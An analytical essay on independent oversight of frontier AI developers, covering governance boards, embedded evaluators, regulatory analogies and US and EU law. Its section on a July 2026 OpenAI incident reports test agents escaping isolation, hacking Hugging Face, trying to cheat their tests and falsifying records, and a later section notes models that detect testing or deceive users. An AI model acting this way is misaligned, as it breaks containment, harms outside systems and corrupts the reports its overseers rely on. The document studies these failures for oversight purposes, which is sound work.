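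Stock market listings will be the next test. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning enormous public offerings by November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Going public should settle Stein-Perlman's complaint, because US securities rules require a company to file its charter. It may also make the trust harder to remove, since thousands of scattered shareholders are harder to organise than a few investment funds. Shareholders would also find it easier to sue directors who neglect a benefit corporation's public purpose. Delaware law normally requires them to own 2 percent of the company's shares, but if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough.

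Pressure on directors will grow once the shares trade, because everyone will see within minutes how much investors think a delay will cost. A director elected by the trust can still vote for a delay, but employees who own shares will see the price fall and may push back. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to quit after the board fired him.

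### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board judges posts on Facebook and Instagram rather than AI models, but it is useful here because it has decided many cases in public. In 2019 Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which pays the board's members and staff. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves it up. The board's ruling on that post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Its recommendations on wider policy are advisory, but Meta has to respond to them.

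In its first five rulings, in January 2021, the board overturned Meta's decisions four times. That May it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, imposed after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the suspension had no end date and gave the company six months to fix that. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. During the case the board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven.

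The board has had much less influence on policy. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts, but can change the rules for all posts without it. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, without first consulting the board. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily", but Meta kept them.

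How much a company loses by obeying probably explains a good deal of this. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, and it gains something from being seen to comply. An order to hold back a new AI model could cost a developer many millions of dollars and lose it a lead over its competitors. The Oversight Board shows that a company will accept binding decisions from outsiders on small matters, but this is weak evidence that one would do so on large matters.

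### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's safety committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but that power was no use in July 2026, when the danger arose during a test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, under weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. The main model involved was a research system that the company never meant to release. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own network.

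The company had early signs of trouble, as it acknowledged in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
2. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident and repaired the damaged system. The leaders handling it didn't know what the other team had seen, or didn't grasp its importance.
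3. By 8 July, OpenAI had restarted the tests. The agents rebuilt their message board the same day and entered Hugging Face's systems over the following days.
4. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The three lines model should close gaps like the one between the team that saw the signs in May and the leaders who handled July's outage.

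Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI already used software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't turned it on for these tests. The company later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI made it in hindsight and had improved the software since the tests.

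When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, it said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. This statement doesn't show whether anyone had told the committee about the signs in May.

### What METR investigated

OpenAI also let two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigate in its offices for six days. They reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seemed mainly to be looking for a way to cheat on their test, which many of them could not pass honestly. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified small parts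 of the record.

The investigation was independent in several respects. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. When they complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the investigators said it hadn't hidden anything important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text.

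OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It covered how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, but excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. So METR could explain what the agents did, but not why the May warning had no effect, which is more useful for judging OpenAI's oversight. For that, the public has mostly OpenAI's own account. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing details, but it chose which ones to publish.

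Like any investigator who needs a company's permission, Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. They said this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

### The warnings executives set aside

Two employees sent the internal warnings that came to light on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord. They had emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further precautions.

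OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development while it strengthened security in research and testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his response in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

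Reporters had seen the emails, so the exchange is fairly well established, but the claim that nothing changed as a result rests on the two employees' word. Their complaint was still a good one, because OpenAI later found in its own analysis that missing monitoring was one reason the attack went unnoticed. As far as these reports show, the emails went to executives rather than to the safety committee, which had a duty to ignore the release schedule and the formal power to delay it.

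Taking concerns to the directors might not have been enough either. Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that employees had been complaining about weak security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work.

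Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it didn't link the firings to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported both accounts, along with a joint letter in which the three said remaining staff were afraid to speak up. In Huo (2026), *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the fired employees alleged that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputed.

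OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee who gets a worrying test result can't tell either, and may decide to keep quiet.

### When a company did stop

OpenAI did sometimes show restraint. After the July attack, it paused part of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. It also wrote clearer rules on which staff can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

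On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI may have gained publicity from the cancellation, but it gave up a valuable model.

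Jain's team belongs to management, and it isn't clear what part the committee played. This is probably the best example of a developer's internal checks changing a costly decision, but independent oversight may have had little to do with it. By then OpenAI had been through a public scandal and two months of damaging disclosures. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but worried that the choice was OpenAI's to make, since it might decide differently next time.

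### What separated the bodies that mattered

| Body | Strongest formal power | What could end or override it | Decisions it is known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Control of any general intelligence | Google, by not convening it | None |
| Google's 2019 council | Advice | Google, at any time | None |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismissing the chief executive | Staff and investors, by threatening to leave | One, reversed within five days |
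| OpenAI's safety committee | Stopping a release | A change in governance, with notice to Delaware | None made public |
| Anthropic's trust | Electing a majority of directors | A large majority of shareholders | Who sits on the board |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on single posts | Meta, by not renewing its funding | Many individual posts |

In these cases, a body's formal power is a poor guide to its performance. DeepMind's board had the greatest power and never used it, while Meta's board routinely uses its very narrow power. Meta's board receives a steady supply of cases without needing an executive's permission, and it publishes its rulings, so everyone can see whether Meta complies. OpenAI's committee might have had more influence in July if a report of an agent escaping its test had gone to Kolter automatically.

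Google's council and OpenAI's 2023 board both collapsed when employees turned against them, though for quite different reasons. Employees at AI companies are often the best source of warnings, but they can also force out an overseer who threatens the value of their shares. A watchdog that plans to block something expensive needs to convince many employees first.

These conclusions are guesses based on six bodies at four companies. Meta's board differs from the others in its funding, its flow of cases, its publicity and how little Meta gives up by obeying it, so nobody can tell which of these explains why it performed differently. The public record also overrepresents failures, because a failed board makes headlines and a committee that quietly persuades a company to wait two weeks leaves no trace. OpenAI's committee may have done this several times.

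Six cases are enough, though, to disprove the claim that legal authority is always sufficient. OpenAI's 2023 board had clear legal authority over its chief executive but couldn't make his dismissal last. The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap that also doesn't depend on the number of cases, since power over releases can't stop an accident during testing. To learn more, outsiders would need to know what the quieter bodies have decided. OpenAI's committee could publish how many releases it has reviewed, delayed or stopped without revealing anything about the models.

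## Do outside evaluators working inside companies solve the problem?

OpenAI's safety committee could stop a release, but it may never have heard that agents were using a forbidden message board during a test. An embedded evaluator, who has an employee's access but works for an outside organization, might have told the committee. The first few months suggest that embedded evaluators find things that visiting evaluators would miss. It is less clear how much of this they can publish, and nobody is required to act on what they find.

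### What a visiting tester misses

AI companies used to bring in outside testers only near the end of a model's development. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, their tests included deception, hacking ability and whether the model would undermine oversight.

These tests can reveal a good deal about a model, but they come late. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company uses its models internally long before it sells them, and that a badly behaved model could do damage then, perhaps by sabotaging the training of its successor. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which a tester can't learn about by prompting a model, and that some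 models can tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not be good evidence of how they behave otherwise.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument well, since no pre-release test would have covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Outside evaluators can learn from a company's documents, but the company chooses which ones they see. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its private evidence was internal materials Anthropic shared, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer in that position can ask only about things she has some reason to suspect.

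If a company promises to monitor every internal use of its models, a visitor can read the policy and ask whether staff follow it. An embedded evaluator can also get a list of that week's experiments and check whether any are running with monitoring switched off. OpenAI was running tests that way in July, and the staff running them had no need to lie about it because nobody from outside was there to ask.

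### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them like colleagues. It gave up the right to veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

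This is a big change from the old terms. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to before the announcement. The three reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but allowed the review to appear without redactions. Readers still had to trust that it would have allowed an unwelcome review too.

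Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

### The pilots at OpenAI

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his three-step plan, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. What followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was a set of pilots with four organisations. Each has its own subject:

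- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring.
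- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz quoted most of these descriptions in a long commentary, and thought that Goodfire's role looked like contract work. That seems right. Goodfire may make the models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is in a poor position to audit it afterwards. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was complimentary about the choice of all four.)

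The fullest account of the terms comes from an evaluator, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Set beside Anthropic's, the terms look like this:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | One agreed subject for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance |
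| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Delay | No veto | OpenAI sees reports first and can ask for a delay |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
| Disagreement | METR can criticise a redaction in public | Transluce can appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can publish which requests OpenAI refused |

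Transluce acknowledged that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read Slack, the tool OpenAI's employees use to message one another. She also thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

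Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right is useful, but an employee with a damaging story will probably notice that publication may depend on her employer's confirmation.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because an internal-only model was central to the July attack. Under these terms, Transluce could discover something similar and be unable to tell the public. It could still tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee depends on executives for its information, so this term helps it more than any other in either arrangement.

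The scope was already in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that Apollo might not reach a definitive result. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the contract. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work, which suggests that this right is valuable.

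### What METR found

The OpenAI pilots are too new to have produced much. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December. At Anthropic, though, METR published its first high-access findings on 5 November, a week after its staff finished the work.

METR had asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. METR's people, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

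- Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.
- On an index that merges many benchmarks, scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4.
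- AI was perhaps responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, though METR called this a guess.

Public scores would have been enough to work out some of the benchmark figures, but not the rest. METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's published risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considered this gap between the public and confidential versions the main story.

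Anthropic's public sentence rounded in the company's favour without being false, as companies do when they report on themselves. An outsider with access caught this within three months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

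The public has to take much of this on METR's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, because a detailed public account of how to accelerate AI research would make the race worse. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and indicate where redactions mattered.

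For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader range than the categories it announced in October. This may be because METR had already started work in August. If so, nobody has yet tested the narrower terms on a report with uncomfortable findings. Even with narrow categories, a company could redact a lot of important evidence, because facts about architecture and training are often the best evidence of how fast it is progressing.

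### The bank examiner comparison

Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Banks have had such examiners for several decades, with mixed results.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep dedicated teams for the largest US banks, and have often housed them in the banks' buildings. Examiners read the reports that go to senior management, question risk managers and internal auditors, and pick particular businesses for closer study. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank in writing to fix it. A bank that doesn't can face fines, restrictions on its business or the removal of its managers. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after a scandal over fake accounts, and kept the limit for seven years. Most of the examiners' ordinary findings stay secret, so they rely on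 legal power, whereas METR has to rely on publicity.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had power over the banks they oversaw but still deferred to them. In 2009, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had failed to head off the financial crisis. Beim, who had free access to staff, reported that people sought consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and gave too much weight to the banks' views. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The examiners depended on the banks for information, and some had come to think they had to stay on good terms to get it.

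Beim urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner it hired afterwards, concluded that Goldman Sachs had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, seven months after she started. She said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding, while the New York Fed said it had dismissed her for her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right.

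Beim's review was a set of interviews at one institution after a disaster, so it can't show what the banks would have done without examiners. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser came closer to answering that question in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The effect of supervision is difficult to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky, which can make supervision appear to cause trouble.

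The three economists got around this by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts. Supervisors in each district give extra attention to its largest banks, so a bank of a given size may rank near the top in one district and well down in another. Records of supervisors' hours showed that the top-ranked banks got more attention, even allowing for their size, complexity and risk. Hirtle and her colleagues matched these banks with similar ones in other districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

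These results are encouraging, and the last one should interest any developer that expects oversight to make it lose the race. But all three authors worked at the New York Fed when they wrote the paper, and it measures the effect of more supervision on banks that already had some. It also can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of threatened punishment. Everything in the study is consistent with Karpf's objection to Amodei's comparison, which is that bank supervisors matter because penalties back them up.

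### Who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

METR, Apollo and other outside evaluators work inside AI companies because the companies invited them, whereas bank examiners work for the state. The best evidence on inspectors invited by the companies they inspect comes from factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

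Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 240 at random to carry on as before. For the other 233, they changed the rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Engineers from local colleges went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
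4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Repeat measurements found that 59 percent were. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which suggests that many were made up.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

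An AI company shouldn't choose and pay its own evaluator, however honest the evaluator is. METR has dealt with the payment problem. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But an organisation whose purpose is studying these systems values that access highly, and a company may respond to a harsh report by inviting a gentler evaluator next time. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who come in. Its stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could use such a right to keep out a difficult person.

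The money problem may also return as the work grows. In September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic also admitted that there is no settled system for funding it. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to large companies. The experts who signed September's open letter wanted evaluators to do no other significant business with a developer, and it's hard to see how Accenture meets that condition.

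Under an AI version of the Gujarat rules, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to appoint evaluators for fixed terms that no company could cut short. A different evaluator would recheck part of each assessment.

The comparison with Gujarat has several weaknesses, though. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and perhaps as few organisations able to assess them. Random assignment would therefore do little more than stop companies from choosing their evaluators. A second engineer can also check an auditor's measurement of chimney emissions, whereas METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so two honest evaluators could disagree about it. The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show which mattered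 most. And the plants cut their emissions partly because the regulator could shut them down if it learned how much they were polluting.

### Friends, secrets and a shortage of people

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with an unqualified no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

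METR's defenders can say that it disclosed the ties itself and that its November reports contradicted Anthropic on a point the company cared about. That is decent evidence against outright capture. The subtler capture Beim described, in which an examiner comes to see things as the bank does, would be harder to spot in one report. Bank regulators rotate senior examiners and make them wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would probably help more, since they are less likely to all belong to the same group of friends.

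Companies also worry that outside evaluators could leak their secrets. An evaluator that works at two rivals, as METR does, could unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other, and each extra organisation gives thieves another way in. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that let them run up charges on public models, and others had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believed nobody had obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

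The usual reply to the secrecy objection is to limit what each person knows and where the data sit. METR (2026) described a system of six confidentiality levels, under which only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators who work on the company's own laptops in its building, as METR does at Anthropic, also have less need to take anything off-site. These measures make the objection manageable, but they also make it harder for evaluators to consult colleagues.

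Critics and supporters both worry about staffing, with good reason. In 2012, The New York Times reported that about 110 federal supervisors worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None worked in the offices of the unit whose trades lost the bank roughly $6 billion that year. METR's team at Anthropic, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, was studying one question, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a team that size couldn't have watched the whole company.

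Funding is growing, and METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But money can't produce experienced people quickly, and the developers are hiring from the same small pool. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a similar caution from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A large consultancy could supply hundreds of staff within a year, but most of them would be learning the subject from the company they were assessing.

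### No power to stop work

Gyges also complained that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true, and the complaint applies at least as strongly to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

Supporters reply that information alone can have an effect. A clear written warning makes it harder for directors to say later that they didn't know, and investors and employees can read a public report. NPR found that METR's November assessment had already prompted calls for new rules on AI that builds its own successors. Separating evaluation from the power to cancel projects may also help, because staff will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator who has that power.

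The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the limits of relying on warnings. When the bank collapsed, its supervisors had 31 findings open against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems, even though they had the legal power to do so. If an AI company is reluctant to fix its problems, an evaluator working there can only write another report, and the company can end her access. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation on frontier AI should include embedded evaluators, which would at least mean that the company could not decide to end their access.

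## Who could make company watchdogs compulsory?

A legislature could make watchdogs a condition of training or selling an advanced model, but none has quite done so. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk, and let them decide how independent their own checkers are.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outsiders to check their work, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law does not require the safety team to be independent,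 so a company whose team reports to the head of product can comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition of such an incident is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether SB 53 covered it probably depends on how lawyers read that exception.

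SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowers. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send the person who made the report monthly updates, and pass the reports to its directors and officers every quarter. It must not punish those staff for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can deal with it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This should help with less obvious kinds of retaliation. But the protection applies only to people whose job is to manage these risks, and it doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

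So California requires a route to the board but doesn't require an independent team to use it. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company with revenue in the billions, for which the publicity is probably a bigger risk.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. Like that law, it requires disclosure but not an independent watchdog inside the company. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

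European law comes closer to requiring a watchdog. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not mention an internal watchdog, but its code of practice does. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter roughly follows the three lines model. Signatories assign different people to own the risks, to monitor them, and to assure the board that the controls work, with support from internal audit or an equivalent.

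OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show that it does in another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

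The closest thing to a compulsory internal watchdog is therefore a voluntary code backed indirectly by large fines. It is unclear whether the Commission could use those fines well. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) questioned whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act and discussed the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

California may soon go further than Europe. Lawmakers there want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

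### A regulator that the industry pays for

The best-known American alternative to an ordinary government agency is a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the US government would oversee. Demis Hassabis, who runs the frontier developer Google DeepMind, proposed it on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

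The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, wherever they came from. The body would start by designing tests with the developers, and later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

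Hassabis also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. This could solve a legal problem, because competitors who privately agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Courts have shielded the securities industry from some antitrust suits where a federal regulator closely supervises the conduct.

Hassabis told Axios that the body he proposed could ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But by the end of September the White House had chosen its voluntary Accord. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described this as sticking with self-regulation.

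### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can do this because federal law makes nearly every firm that trades securities for the public join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA, so brokers can't avoid its rules without leaving the business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that wanted to stop a dangerous release overnight might face the same objection, so a government official would probably have to sign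 the order.

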